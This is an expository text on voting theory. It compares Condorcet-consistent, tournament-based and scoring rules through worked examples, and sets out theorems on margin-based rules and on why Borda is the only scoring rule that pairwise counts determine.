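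A four-candidate example from *p-orderings* (Aazami and Bray, 2025) illustrates the rules. Its margins are all odd, so Debord's theorem guarantees that ballots with these margins exist, and the construction above produces the table with 33 voters.

| Margin of | over a | over b | over c | over d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 1 | 11 | −7 |
| b | −1 | – | 5 | 3 |
| c | −11 | −5 | – | 9 |
| d | 7 | −3 | −9 | – |

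Every candidate loses at least one pairwise contest, so there is no Condorcet winner. Ranked pairs accepts a over c (11) and then c over d (9). It rejects d over a (7), because a is already above c and c above d. The remaining wins, b over c, b over d and a over b, cause no conflict, so the final ranking is abcd and a wins.

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. The worst defeats are a's loss to d by 7, b's loss to a by 1, c's loss to a by 11 and d's loss to c by 9, so b wins.

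| Rule | Elects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | a | rejects only d's win over a |
| Kemeny | a | abcd totals 22, and the best ranking with b on top totals 20 |
| Minimax | b | worst defeat is by 1 |
| Schulze | b | strongest path from b to a is 5, from a to b only 1 |
| Black | b | Borda score 7, against 5 for a |
| Split Cycle | a and b | the wins over both are the weakest in some cycle |

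Minimax and ranked pairs disagree because they give different weight to a's 1-vote win over b. Under minimax the win hardly matters, since it is the smallest defeat in the table. Ranked pairs also processes it last, but it doesn't contradict the pairs already locked in, so it decides between a and b.

Aazami and Bray show that Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs belong to a single family. Each rule in the family scores a ranking by raising the margin of every majority the ranking overrides to the power p and adding the results, then chooses the ranking with the smallest total. Kemeny's rule is the case p = 1. If all margins are different and nonzero, every large enough p gives ranked pairs. As p approaches zero, the total approaches the number of overridden majorities.

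The power p sets how much worse one large override is than several small ones. If one ranking overrides margins of 10 and 2 and another overrides margins of 8 and 5, the first has the lower total penalty at p = 1 (12 against 13), but the second does at p = 2 (89 against 104). Apart from a constant factor, powers of the margin are the only continuous penalties that depend only on the margin's size, never decrease as the margin grows, and always give the same ranking when all the votes are multiplied by the same number.

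*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) lists minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule, Split Cycle and Kemeny's rule as equivalent when there are three candidates. In a cycle, they all drop the weakest of the three majorities, as Condorcet proposed in 1785. Black's rule can choose differently. With three abc ballots, one bca and four cab, a beats b by 6, c beats a by 2, and b and c tie. Minimax elects c, who loses to neither a nor b. There is no Condorcet winner, so Black's rule elects a, whose Borda score is 4 against 2 for c.

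The rules have different faults with four or more candidates. Suppose a, b and c beat each other in a cycle by 5 votes each, and d loses to all three by 1. Minimax elects d because d's worst defeat is the smallest. Schulze's rule, ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule never elect a candidate who loses to every other candidate. However, finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with four voters, whereas the minimax and Schulze winners are quick to compute.

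Holliday counts more than 300 single-winner elections in the United States with ranked ballots and at least three candidates, and knows of only two without a Condorcet winner. In the rest, all six rules would have elected the same person. For public elections with four finalists, like Alaska's, he recommends a simpler margin-based rule that elects the candidate with the most pairwise wins and breaks ties in favor of the candidate with the smallest loss. In the table above, a and b each have two wins, and b is elected because its loss by 1 is smaller than a's loss by 7.

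### Same counts, different winners

Two profiles with four voters each show that plurality is not computable from the weighted tournament.

| | abc, abc, bac, cba | abc, bac, bac, cab |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 2–2 | 2–2 |
| a against c | 3–1 | 3–1 |
| b against c | 3–1 | 3–1 |
| First places for a, b, c | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Plurality winner | a | b |

Both profiles contain the ballots abc and bac. The first adds the reversal pair abc and cba, and the second adds the reversal pair bac and cab. Either pair adds one vote to each side of every contest, so the pairwise counts are the same for both profiles. But the first pair gives a first place to a, while the second gives one to b.

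With three candidates, reversal pairs are all that the counts leave open. The six possible ballots form three reversal pairs, and the margins determine by how much each ballot outnumbers its reverse:

- number of abc − number of cba = (M(a, b) + M(b, c))/2
- number of acb − number of bca = (M(a, c) − M(b, c))/2
- number of bac − number of cab = (M(a, c) − M(a, b))/2

After we cancel every reversal pair in a three-candidate profile, the margins determine the remaining ballots. The counts also determine n, and therefore how many reversal pairs we cancelled. Only the mix of the three kinds of pair is unknown. For the two four-voter profiles, the formulas give 1, 0 and 1, corresponding to the ballots abc and bac that both profiles share.

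With four candidates, ballots can cancel in other ways. The ballots abcd and badc have the same pairwise counts as abdc and bacd, although neither profile contains a reversal pair. In both, the voters split 1–1 on a against b and on c against d, and agree on every other pair. With n fixed, the list of ballot counts for four candidates has 17 more free entries than the weighted tournament, so there are 17 independent ways to change the ballots without changing the pairwise counts. Exchanging one kind of reversal pair for another accounts for 11 of them.

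Like plurality, IRV can't be computed from the weighted tournament because it needs first-place counts. Ding and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and the candidates D, M and R.

| Ballot | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| DMR | 40 | 37 |
| DRM | 0 | 3 |
| RMD | 32 | 29 |
| MRD | 28 | 31 |
| IRV eliminates | M | R |
| IRV elects | R | M |

In both elections M beats R 68–32, M beats D 60–40 and R beats D 60–40, so M is the Condorcet winner. In the first election M has only 28 first places and is eliminated first. Those 28 ballots pass to R, who beats D 60–40. In the second election R has 29 first places to M's 31, so R is eliminated and M beats D 60–40.

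Moving three voters on each side is enough to change the result because M and R were close on first places. A similar change can work whenever IRV eliminates the Condorcet winner first among three candidates. Suppose M trails R by g first places, and more than g/2 voters cast RMD and more than g/2 cast DMR. If we move just over g/2 voters from RMD to MRD and the same number from DMR to DRM, the pairwise counts stay the same, but M now has more first places than R. M then survives the first round and wins the last one.

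According to an analysis that Brandt and colleagues cite, IRV passed over the Condorcet winner, Montroll, in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. It elected Kiss, while Wright had the most first-place votes. The city later reversed its decision to use IRV.

Always electing the Condorcet winner does not make a rule margin-based. One proposal elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and uses IRV if there isn't. Consider these two profiles:

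- abc, abc, bca, cab, cba
- abc, bca, cab, cab, bac

In both profiles, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 3–2, so the rule uses IRV instead. In the first profile, b has the fewest first places, the bca ballot passes to c, and c wins. In the second, a has the fewest, the abc ballot passes to b, and b wins.

### Two conditions that amount to using margins

The requirement that a rule use only margins is hard to judge as a principle of fairness, because it refers to a table of margins rather than to voters. Ding and colleagues proved that, on complete ballots, a rule is margin-based exactly when it satisfies two conditions on how it treats voters.

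If two voters both rank x immediately above y, *Preferential Equality* requires the outcome to be the same whichever one of them switches the two candidates. *Neutral Reversal*, which the mathematician Donald Saari used in 2003, requires that adding a reversal pair to the profile not change the outcome.

IRV violates Preferential Equality in the 100-voter example. With 40 DMR, 31 MRD and 29 RMD ballots, R is eliminated first and M wins. Suppose R then persuades three voters to rank R immediately above M instead of immediately below. If they are D supporters, their ballots change from DMR to DRM and M still wins, as in the second election in the table. If they are M supporters, their ballots change from MRD to RMD, so M is eliminated first and R wins, as in the first election. The same change affects the winner when M supporters make it but not when D supporters do. We can go from the second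 election to the first by replacing the three persuaded D supporters with M supporters one at a time. The winner must change at one of these steps, so comparing one D supporter with one M supporter is enough to show the violation.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. When either of two voters moves y above x, M(x, y) falls by 2 and no other margin changes, so a margin-based rule satisfies Preferential Equality. It also satisfies Neutral Reversal, because a reversal pair changes no margin.

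For the other half, we have to show that a rule with both properties gives the same outcome for any two profiles with the same margins. We do this by rewriting both profiles, without changing the outcome, until they are identical.

1. Suppose a voter ranks x immediately above y, and we want to switch the two. First add two voters with the ballots yxL and (reverse of L)xy. These are a reversal pair, so by Neutral Reversal the outcome stays the same.
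2. Now let the original voter move y above x, and let the new voter with yxL move x above y. By Preferential Equality the outcome again stays the same, because it does not matter which of the two voters has x above y and which has y above x.
3. The original voter now has the ballot we wanted. The two new voters have xyL and (reverse of L)xy, the pair from McGarvey's construction, which raises the margin of x over y by 2. They make up for the switch.
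4. Repeat this until every original voter has the candidates in alphabetical order. Any ballot can reach that order by switching neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each wrongly ordered pair switches once.

At the end there are n alphabetical ballots, plus one McGarvey pair for each voter and each pair of candidates that the voter had out of order. The number of McGarvey pairs for x over y is the number of voters who preferred x to y, which is an entry in the table of counts, so two profiles with the same counts end up as the same profile. If two profiles have the same margins but different sizes, they differ by an even number of voters, and we first add reversal pairs to the smaller one until the sizes match.

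The argument also requires the rule to ignore who casts which ballot, which follows from Neutral Reversal. We can replace a voter with a newcomer who has the same ballot by first adding the newcomer and a third person with the reverse ballot. We then remove the original voter and the third person, who are also a reversal pair.

Here is what happens to the two profiles that defeated plurality. In abc, abc, bac, cba, two voters prefer b to a, one prefers c to a and one prefers c to b. The same is true of abc, bac, bac, cab. Rewriting either one gives four abc ballots and four McGarvey pairs:

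- bac and cba, twice, for b over a
- cab and bca, for c over a
- cba and acb, for c over b

Both profiles therefore become the same set of twelve ballots. Any rule that elects different winners in the two original elections, as plurality does, must break one of the two conditions. The proof doesn't depend on the kind of outcome the rule returns, so it also holds for rules that return a ranking or a lottery over the candidates.

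With three candidates, Neutral Reversal is sufficient by itself, because two profiles with the same margins differ only in their reversal pairs. With four or more, neither condition implies the other. The Pareto rule satisfies Preferential Equality, since it depends only on counts and both switches change the counts in the same way, but it violates Neutral Reversal, as the ballots abc, abc, cba showed. The scoring rule with points 2, 1, 1, 0 satisfies Neutral Reversal, because a reversal pair gives every candidate 2 points and so never changes the winner. It violates Preferential Equality, because a voter who switches their first and second choices changes the scores, while a voter who switches their second and third does not.

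### Should a rule satisfy them?

Preferential Equality goes further than the common requirement that a rule treat all voters alike. Plurality and IRV both meet that requirement, since it makes no difference who casts which ballot. But in the first 100-voter election, the 40 voters with DMR had no say in the choice between M and R, because IRV kept their votes with D until the end. They all preferred M to R, and M would have beaten R 68–32, so they had a reasonable complaint when R won.

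The case against Preferential Equality starts from the positionalist view that Gärdenfors described, that a candidate's place in the ranking should matter. With ten candidates, a voter who swaps their first and second choices may have carefully reconsidered, while a swap of the eighth and ninth may mean almost nothing if the voter had barely heard of either. Preferential Equality gives both swaps the same weight. A supporter of IRV can add that first choices deserve special weight, because a candidate who is many people's second choice and few people's first may have little real backing.

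How convincing this is depends on whether a rank indicates how strongly a voter feels. A ranked ballot does not record strength of feeling, and Ding and colleagues limit their condition to candidates who are neighbours on both ballots. Neither voter places anyone between x and y, so a critic can't argue that one of them shows a wider gap, and has to argue instead that the same one-place gap means more near the top. That may well be true of many voters in long ballots, but I know of no reason why it should be true of every voter, and a rule that assumes it will sometimes overrule a large majority, as IRV does here.

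One argument for Neutral Reversal is that two voters with opposite ballots disagree about every pair of candidates, so their votes cancel in every pairwise comparison. Opposite votes already cancel this way under majority rule between two candidates.

Critics can object that opposite ballots may still have something in common. The voters who cast abc and cba both put b in the middle. Someone looking for a compromise could count this in b's favour, since neither voter ranks b last, and a supporter of plurality could count it against b, since neither ranks b first. With points 1, s and 0, the pair gives 1 point each to a and c and 2s to b, so it helps b if s is more than 1/2 and hurts b if s is less. Because these two readings conflict, it is harder to use either as a general objection.

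A second objection is that Neutral Reversal requires a rule to treat a 1–0 result like a 501–500 result, because adding 500 reversal pairs turns the first into the second. This seems harmless for picking a winner, since a majority of one is enough in a two-candidate election of any size. But it is a problem if the rule should protect unanimous preferences, as the Pareto rule does, or require a two-thirds majority to change the status quo. For these purposes, pairwise counts are more useful than margins. When ballots are complete, the margins and the number of voters, n, are enough to determine the counts.

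Holliday uses the theorem to explain why he considers only margin-based rules, but he adds that it does not settle whether others should do the same.

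## What is lost when only the winner of each pairing is recorded

Four candidates form six pairs, and the tournament records only the winner of each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tournaments, however many people vote. The tournament still identifies the Condorcet winner when there is one, because that candidate wins every pairing. But when the majorities form a cycle, a rule that uses only the tournament cannot take into account which majorities were narrow.

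Without the sizes of the margins, the four-candidate table in the previous section shows only that a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. No candidate beats all three others. Brandt and colleagues use the same tournament as an example in their handbook. The definitions below assume an odd number of voters, so that no pairing ends in a tie.

### Six rules that need only the tournament

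- *Copeland's rule* elects the candidate with the highest score, counting wins minus losses.
- The *top cycle*, or Smith set, is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it.
- The *uncovered set* contains every candidate whom no rival covers. Candidate x *covers* y if x beats y and also beats everyone whom y beats.
- The *Banks set* uses groups of candidates with no cycle among them. If adding any further candidate to such a group would create a cycle, the group's top candidate belongs to the Banks set.
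- *Slater's rule* finds the ranking that overrides the fewest majorities and elects the candidate at its top.
- The *bipartisan set* comes from a game in which two parties each secretly name a candidate, and the party whose candidate beats the other's wins a point. There is exactly one best way to randomise in this game, and the set contains every candidate whom that strategy sometimes names.

In the example, a and b each have two wins and one loss, while c and d each have one win and two losses, so a and b tie under Copeland's rule.

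The top cycle contains all four candidates. Since a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, the wins form a loop, so any smaller group has a member who loses to someone outside it.

The uncovered set is a, b and d. Candidate b covers c because b beats both c and d, the only candidate c beats. No one covers d, because a rival would have to beat both d and a, and only d beats a. Only d could cover a, but d loses to b, whom a beats. Only a could cover b, but a loses to d, whom b beats. The uncovered set is also the set of candidates who can reach every rival through a chain of at most two wins. Candidate c needs three to reach b, since c beats d, d beats a and a beats b.

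| Rule | Elects |
|---|---|
| Slater | a |
| Copeland | a, b |
| Uncovered set, Banks set, bipartisan set | a, b, d |
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d |

Slater's rule elects a because the ranking abcd reverses only one pairwise result, d's win over a, and every other ranking reverses more. The best strategy in the two-party game names a, b and d with probability one third each. A party that names c against this strategy loses two times in three, because c beats d but loses to a and b.

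The uncovered set contains the Copeland winners, because a candidate who covers another has all of the other's wins and at least one more. It also contains the Slater winners, the Banks set and the bipartisan set, and it lies inside the top cycle. The uncovered set, the Banks set and the bipartisan set can differ in larger tournaments. The handbook gives a five-candidate tournament in which the uncovered set has four members and the bipartisan set has three, and a seven-candidate tournament in which the Banks set leaves out one of the four uncovered candidates.

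Rules that use only the winner of each pairing can still be hard to compute. Copeland's rule, the top cycle, the uncovered set and the bipartisan set are quick to compute. But deciding whether a given candidate wins under Slater's rule is NP-hard, even with only 13 voters, and the same question for the Banks set is NP-complete with only five. Finding one member of the Banks set is easy, though. We go through the candidates in any order and keep each one who beats everyone kept so far, and the last one kept is in the set.

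If n is even and some pairings end in ties, each rule must also specify how to treat them. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and a and c tie. The Smith set then contains all three, because no smaller group beats everyone outside it. The Schwartz set, a variant, contains only a, the one candidate who loses to nobody.

### One cycle, two sets of margins

The smallest example of what the tournament loses has nine voters and three candidates. In both elections below, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

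| | 2 abc, 4 bca, 3 cab | 3 abc, 2 bca, 4 cab |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 5 |
| b over c | 3 | 1 |
| c over a | 5 | 3 |
| Minimax and Kemeny | b | c |
| Borda | b and c tie | a and c tie |
| Any neutral tournament rule | all three tie | all three tie |

A rule is *neutral* if renaming the candidates on the ballots renames the winners in the same way. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a, the three-candidate cycle stays the same. So a neutral rule that uses only the tournament must elect all three if it elects any of them.

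Minimax, Kemeny's rule and Borda's rule therefore cannot be computed from the tournament. The tournament does not record which win in the cycle is weakest, so ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle, which agree with minimax on these two elections, cannot be computed from it either.

### What the sizes add

Three of the tournament rules have a close relative that uses margins.

| Tournament rule | What it adds up | Weighted counterpart | What it adds up |
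|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | wins minus losses | Borda | margins |
| Slater | number of majorities overridden | Kemeny | total margin overridden |
| Bipartisan set | games won | Essential set | margins won |

If all the margins in an election are equal, the two rules in each row elect the same candidates. In the third row, the game stays the same except that a party wins as many points as its candidate's margin. A *maximal lottery* is a best way to randomise in this game, and the essential set contains every candidate with a positive chance in some maximal lottery. In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. With margins of 1, 3 and 5, the chances of a, b and c are 3/9, 5/9 and 1/9, and with margins of 5, 1 and 3 they are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The lottery that defines the bipartisan set gives each candidate a chance of 1/3 in both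 elections.

These chances do not measure strength. With margins of 1 for a over b, 5 for b over c and 3 for c over a, the lottery gives a the highest chance, although b loses by the smallest margin.

With four candidates, a rule that uses the sizes of the margins can elect someone whom almost every tournament rule excludes. The table below compares the margins from the previous section with a new set that has the same winner in each pairing. All the margins are odd, so some set of ballots produces each column.

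| | Earlier margins | New margins |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 13 |
| d over a | 7 | 11 |
| c over d | 9 | 7 |
| b over d | 3 | 5 |
| b over c | 5 | 3 |
| a over c | 11 | 1 |
| Copeland | a, b | a, b |
| Borda | b | a, c |
| Slater | a | a |
| Kemeny | a | c |
| Minimax | b | c |
| Essential set | a, b, d | a, c, d |

Under the new margins, Slater's rule still elects a, since this overrides only one majority, d's win over a, though that win has a margin of 11. Kemeny's rule instead elects c with the ranking cdab, which overrides three wins with a total margin of 9. Ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle also elect c.

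Candidate c wins under these rules even though b covers c when only the winner of each pairing is recorded. If margins count, the condition is stricter. To cover y, x must beat y and have at least as large a margin as y against every other candidate. Here b beats d by 5 but c beats d by 7, so b no longer covers c.

Using margins instead of only the winner of each pairing can shrink or enlarge the set of winning candidates. *Choosing from a weighted tournament* (De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon, 2000) compares tournament rules with their weighted counterparts. The weighted top cycle always lies inside the ordinary one, but the weighted uncovered set always contains the ordinary one. The bipartisan set and its weighted version can have no candidate in common. All Borda winners belong to the weighted uncovered set, because a candidate who covers another in the weighted sense has a higher Borda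 score.

### Ranking the margins by size

Many rules that use margins, such as minimax and ranked pairs, need only the order of the margins, not their sizes. They can be computed from a summary that records who wins each pairing and how the pairings rank by size of margin. This summary holds more information than the tournament and less than the weighted tournament. Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025) call it the *ordinal margin matrix* in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, and prove that every such ordering comes from some set of ballots.

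Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule, Split Cycle, the weighted uncovered set and River, a relative of ranked pairs, can all be computed from the pairwise margins. So can every rule that needs only the winner of each pairing.

Borda's rule needs the sizes of the margins, not just their order. Suppose a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 7. The Borda scores are −6 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c, so c wins. If b's win over c grows from 3 to 5, the order of the margins is unchanged but the scores become −6, 4 and 2, and b wins. Minimax elects b both times. Brandt and colleagues found that, with three candidates, only two of the Condorcet-consistent rules they compared need more than the order. These are Black's rule, which falls back on Borda scores, and Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

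With three candidates, Kemeny's rule needs only the order of the margins, because it overrides just the smallest win in a cycle. With four, it may have to compare one large win with the sum of several small ones. Under the new margins in the table above, it overrides wins of 1, 3 and 5, which total 9, rather than one of 11. Adding 2 to each of the four smallest margins leaves the order unchanged but raises that total to 15, so Kemeny's rule overrides the 11 instead and elects a. Minimax and ranked pairs still elect c.

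Aazami and Bray describe a family of rules that penalise each overridden margin by a power of its size. Slater's rule is the limit as the power nears zero, ranked pairs corresponds to a very large power, and Kemeny's rule lies between them. Slater's rule needs only the winner of each pairing and ranked pairs needs only the order of the margins by size, but Kemeny's rule needs the sizes.

The names for these summaries are easy to confuse. The label C1.5 refers to the margins themselves, not their order. De Donder and colleagues proposed it for rules that use margins instead of the two separate counts. They then dropped the distinction and defined C2 by margins, because every C2 rule they considered from the literature used only margins. *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (2024) also uses C1.5 in this sense, as a looser condition than depending only on the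 order. The meaning of C2 varies more. Fishburn defined it by counts, while Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, define it by margins. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) calls rules that need only the order of the margins "qualitative-margin based".

For a fixed number of candidates, the match-ups can be ordered by margin in only finitely many ways, however many people vote. A computer can therefore settle some questions for any number of voters. For example, Simple Stable Voting goes through the match-ups from the largest margin to the smallest, including negative margins, and elects x at the first match-up "x against y" in which x would win if y were removed. Researchers had conjectured that its winner is always one of Split Cycle's winners when no two margins are equal. Years of searching by hand and by random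 sampling found no counterexample. With six candidates there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ orderings without ties. Holliday and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once, to prove the conjecture for six candidates and find a counterexample with seven.

### The case for ignoring size

With only two candidates, a majority of one elects the winner just as a majority of a thousand does. Someone who accepts this can ask why a narrow majority should count for less once a third candidate stands. Many committees in effect treat all majorities alike. Under the amendment procedure, common in the English-speaking world, two proposals face each other in a majority vote, the winner faces the next proposal, and so on. If all voters know one another's preferences and look ahead, the result depends only on the tournament and the order of the votes.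 According to Brandt and colleagues' handbook, the proposals that can win under some order are exactly those in the Banks set.

When majority preferences form a cycle, every candidate in it loses to another, so electing any of them overrules a majority. With 2 abc, 4 bca and 3 cab ballots, electing b overrules the five voters who prefer a to b, electing c overrules the six who prefer b to c, and electing a overrules the seven who prefer c to a. A rule that uses only the winner of each pairing does not have these numbers, so it cannot determine which choice overrules the fewest voters.

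However, using the size of the margins gives voters more opportunities to vote strategically. Brandt and Lederer give an example with five voters who cast abc, abc, cab, cab and bca. Here a beats b by 3, b beats c by 1 and c beats a by 1, so a and c tie under minimax. If the bca voter votes cba instead, c beats both rivals and wins alone, which this voter prefers to a tie between a and c. Under the top cycle, the same change turns a three-way tie into a win for c. This eliminates both the voter's favourite, b, and last choice, a, so it is not clearly an improvement.

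Brandt and Lederer count a change of outcome as a gain only if the voter prefers every candidate it adds to all the original winners, and every new winner to all the candidates it removes. They prove that the top cycle is the only margin-based rule that satisfies three conditions:

- No voter can ever gain, in this sense, by casting a false ballot.
- Copying every ballot the same number of times does not change the outcome.
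- Every possible set of candidates is the outcome of some election.

A rule that may use every margin must therefore ignore their sizes to meet these conditions.

The top cycle has a serious fault of its own, because it can elect a candidate even when every voter prefers the same rival. The ballots abcd, bcda and dabc produce the four-candidate tournament from the start of this section. All three voters rank b above c, yet the top cycle includes c. According to the handbook, a tournament rule avoids this fault if and only if it always chooses from the uncovered set. But no such rule meets Brandt and Lederer's condition on false ballots. They consider the fault tolerable because the voters in a large electorate rarely all prefer one candidate to another.

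The uncovered set avoids the fault by excluding c from every election with this tournament, including the one with the new margins, where b beats c by only 3 votes and five of the weighted rules elect c. A rule that uses only the tournament gives the same result whether voters prefer b to c unanimously or narrowly.

### How often tournament rules tie

Tournament rules often leave several winners. Of the 64 possible tournaments with four candidates, half have a Condorcet winner, and all six rules elect that candidate alone. In another 8, three candidates form a cycle and each beats the fourth, and all six rules elect those three. The other 24 are the example above with the candidates' names rearranged.

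| Rule | Tournaments with a single winner | Average number of winners |
|---|---|---|
| Slater | 56 of 64 | 1.25 |
| Copeland | 32 of 64 | 1.63 |
| Uncovered, Banks and bipartisan sets | 32 of 64 | 2 |
| Top cycle | 32 of 64 | 2.38 |

With four candidates, Copeland's rule produces a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner. The six pairings produce six wins, but if nobody had three wins and only one candidate had two, the total would be at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. Holliday's rule for elections with four finalists also starts by counting wins, so when there is no Condorcet winner it needs a margin to break the tie.

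Some tournament rules still leave many candidates tied as the number of candidates grows. If a coin toss decides each pairing, the bipartisan set contains half the candidates on average, and the handbook reports that the uncovered set and the Banks set almost always contain all of them. Ties also protect against strategic voting. The handbook notes that if a tournament rule elects Condorcet winners and sometimes picks a single winner when no Condorcet winner exists, some voter can gain by casting a false ballot, even if a gain requires the voter to like every new winner at least as much as every old one.

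Margins remove most ties, but Split Cycle can still leave several candidates undefeated even when no two margins are equal. For seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, *Split Cycle* (2020) reports that this rule gives several winners in about 1% more elections than Schulze's rule, and that it narrows the field much more than the top cycle does.

Majorities in real elections are much less random than coin tosses. Nearly all the American elections Holliday counts had a Condorcet winner, and in those elections all six tournament rules would have elected a single candidate.

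## Why Borda is the only scoring rule that pairwise counts can compute

Either the weighted tournament or the rank-frequency matrix is enough to compute Borda's rule. The tournament without weights is not, because the scores depend on the sizes of the margins. No other scoring rule can be computed from both tables, because the Borda scores are the only information the two share.

### Borda scores as row sums

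A candidate at rank k on a ballot stands above m−k rivals, and Borda gives that candidate m−k points. Each point therefore corresponds to one rival whom the voter ranks lower. Over all ballots, x's Borda score is the number of times a voter prefers x to some rival, which is the sum of x's row in the weighted tournament. In the five-voter profile abc, abc, bca, cab, bac, both tables give the same scores:

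| | Over a | Over b | Over c | Row sum | Borda score from the ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 6 |
| b | 2 | – | 4 | 6 | 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 6 |
| c | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 1×2 + 1×1 + 3×0 = 3 |

Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, thinks that Borda himself probably discovered this.

Adding up x's margins instead of the counts gives twice x's Borda score minus n(m−1). *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) calls such a score *centred*, because it is zero for a candidate with an average Borda score. Here the centred scores are 2, 2 and −4.

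A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every rival, so their Borda score is above average and they can never come last. Likewise, a Condorcet loser, who loses to every rival, can never come first. Daugherty and colleagues note that every other scoring rule sometimes ranks the Condorcet winner last. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) compares scoring rules by whether they elect Condorcet losers, and proves that Borda is the only one that dominates any other.

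### Two tests for a scoring rule

Suppose a scoring rule gives w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ ... ≥ wₘ points for the m ranks, where the points are not all equal. If we can compute the rule from pairwise counts, it must meet two conditions.

Suppose a scoring rule gives wₖ points for rank k among m candidates, and its winners depend only on the pairwise counts. A ballot and its reverse together produce a 1–1 result in every pairwise contest, so the rule must choose the same winners for every such pair of ballots. A candidate at rank k on one ballot is at rank m+1−k on the other and gets wₖ + wₘ₊₁₋ₖ points in total. If this sum were larger for some ranks than for others, only some of the candidates would win, and swapping a winner with a loser on both ballots would change the winners without changing the counts. The sum must therefore be the same for every k.

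With three candidates, this means that w₁ + w₃ = 2w₂, so second place is worth the average of first and last, which is the Borda rule. With four or more candidates, other rules also meet this condition. Each candidate's points from a reversal pair always add up to 0 under 1, 0, ..., 0, −1, and to 6 under 6, 5, 1, 0, an example from Daugherty and colleagues.

In the second test, two voters swap a and b in opposite directions. One changes abcd to bacd, and the other changes cbad to cabd. Neither changes any other comparison, so all the pairwise counts stay the same.

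| Points | abcd and cbad | bacd and cabd |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 1, 0 | b wins with 10, a and c have 7 | a wins with 10, b and c have 7 |
| 1, 0, 0, −1 | a and c tie | b and c tie |
| Borda: 3, 2, 1, 0 | a, b and c tie | a, b and c tie |

The two non-Borda rules fail because they give the two voters' swaps of a and b unequal effects. The first voter swaps them between first and second place, which changes each candidate's score by w₁ − w₂ points. The second voter swaps them between second and third place, which changes each score by w₂ − w₃.

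The same argument works for any two ranks k and j. If one voter ranks x at k and y at k+1, and another ranks y at j and x at j+1, then x leads y on these two ballots by the score gap between ranks k and k+1 minus the gap between ranks j and j+1. If both voters swap the two candidates, x trails y by the same amount.

To make this difference decide the election, we add voters who rank x and y in the top two places, half in each order, and rotate the other candidates through the lower ranks. These voters give x and y equal points, and with enough of them every other candidate scores below both. So if two gaps differ, there are two profiles with the same pairwise counts and different winners. A scoring rule that pairwise counts can compute must therefore have equal gaps, which makes it Borda up to a shift and a change of scale.

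These tests are Neutral Reversal and Preferential Equality applied to scoring rules. The swap test alone would be enough, but the debate over Borda's merits is mostly about reversal pairs. *How should we score athletes and candidates* (2019) also uses reversal to derive Borda, but in a different way. It requires that reversing every ballot reverse the result, and that removing a candidate whom everyone ranks first leave the order of the others unchanged. The first condition means that the gaps between consecutive scores must be the same forwards and backwards. The second means that this must still hold after the first gap is deleted, which is possible only if all the gaps are equal.

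Saari proves a stronger result for three candidates. For any scoring rule except Borda, any ranking of the candidates, and any set of pairwise majority results, even contradictory ones, some profile produces that ranking under the rule and those pairwise results.

One can also single out Borda without assuming a scoring rule at all. Chebotarev and Shamis (2006), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, describe a 1974 theorem by Peyton Young, who showed that Borda is the only neutral rule with three properties:

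- *Faithfulness*: with a single voter, that voter's favourite wins.
- *Cancellation*: if every pairwise contest is a tie, all the candidates win.
- *Reinforcement*: if two groups of voters have some winners in common, the combined group elects exactly those.

### What the two tables share

We can treat a profile as a list of m! numbers, which count the voters who cast each possible ballot. Merging two electorates adds their lists, their rank-frequency matrices and their weighted tournaments, so the matrix and the tournament are both linear functions of the profile. The matrix contains (m−1)² + 1 independent numbers and the weighted tournament contains m(m−1)/2 + 1, where the added 1 accounts for the number of voters.

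| Candidates | Possible ballots | Rank-frequency matrix | Weighted tournament | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 82 | 46 | 10 |

The shared numbers are the m Borda scores. They include the number of voters, since the scores add up to n × m(m−1)/2.

The swap test also shows why the matrix and the pairwise counts share nothing beyond Borda scores. Suppose we compute a total from the matrix by giving each candidate their own points for each rank. If we could also compute this total from the pairwise counts, swapping neighbours x and y would have to change it by the same amount wherever they appear on the ballot. The gaps between consecutive ranks in x's points and in y's points would then differ by the same constant at every rank. So each candidate's points are the sum of a pattern common to all candidates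 and a linear term with the candidate's own slope. The common pattern contributes the same amount on every ballot, because every ballot fills every rank. The linear term contributes a multiple of the candidate's Borda score.

Daugherty and colleagues prove that Borda is unique by splitting the space of profiles into pieces that each map to themselves when the candidates are renamed. Apart from the number of voters, a scoring rule depends on a single piece with m−1 independent numbers. The pieces used by two different scoring rules have no nonzero element in common, unless one rule is the reverse of the other. The weighted tournament contains only one piece of this type, the one Borda uses. The only other scoring rule that uses it is reversed Borda, which elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

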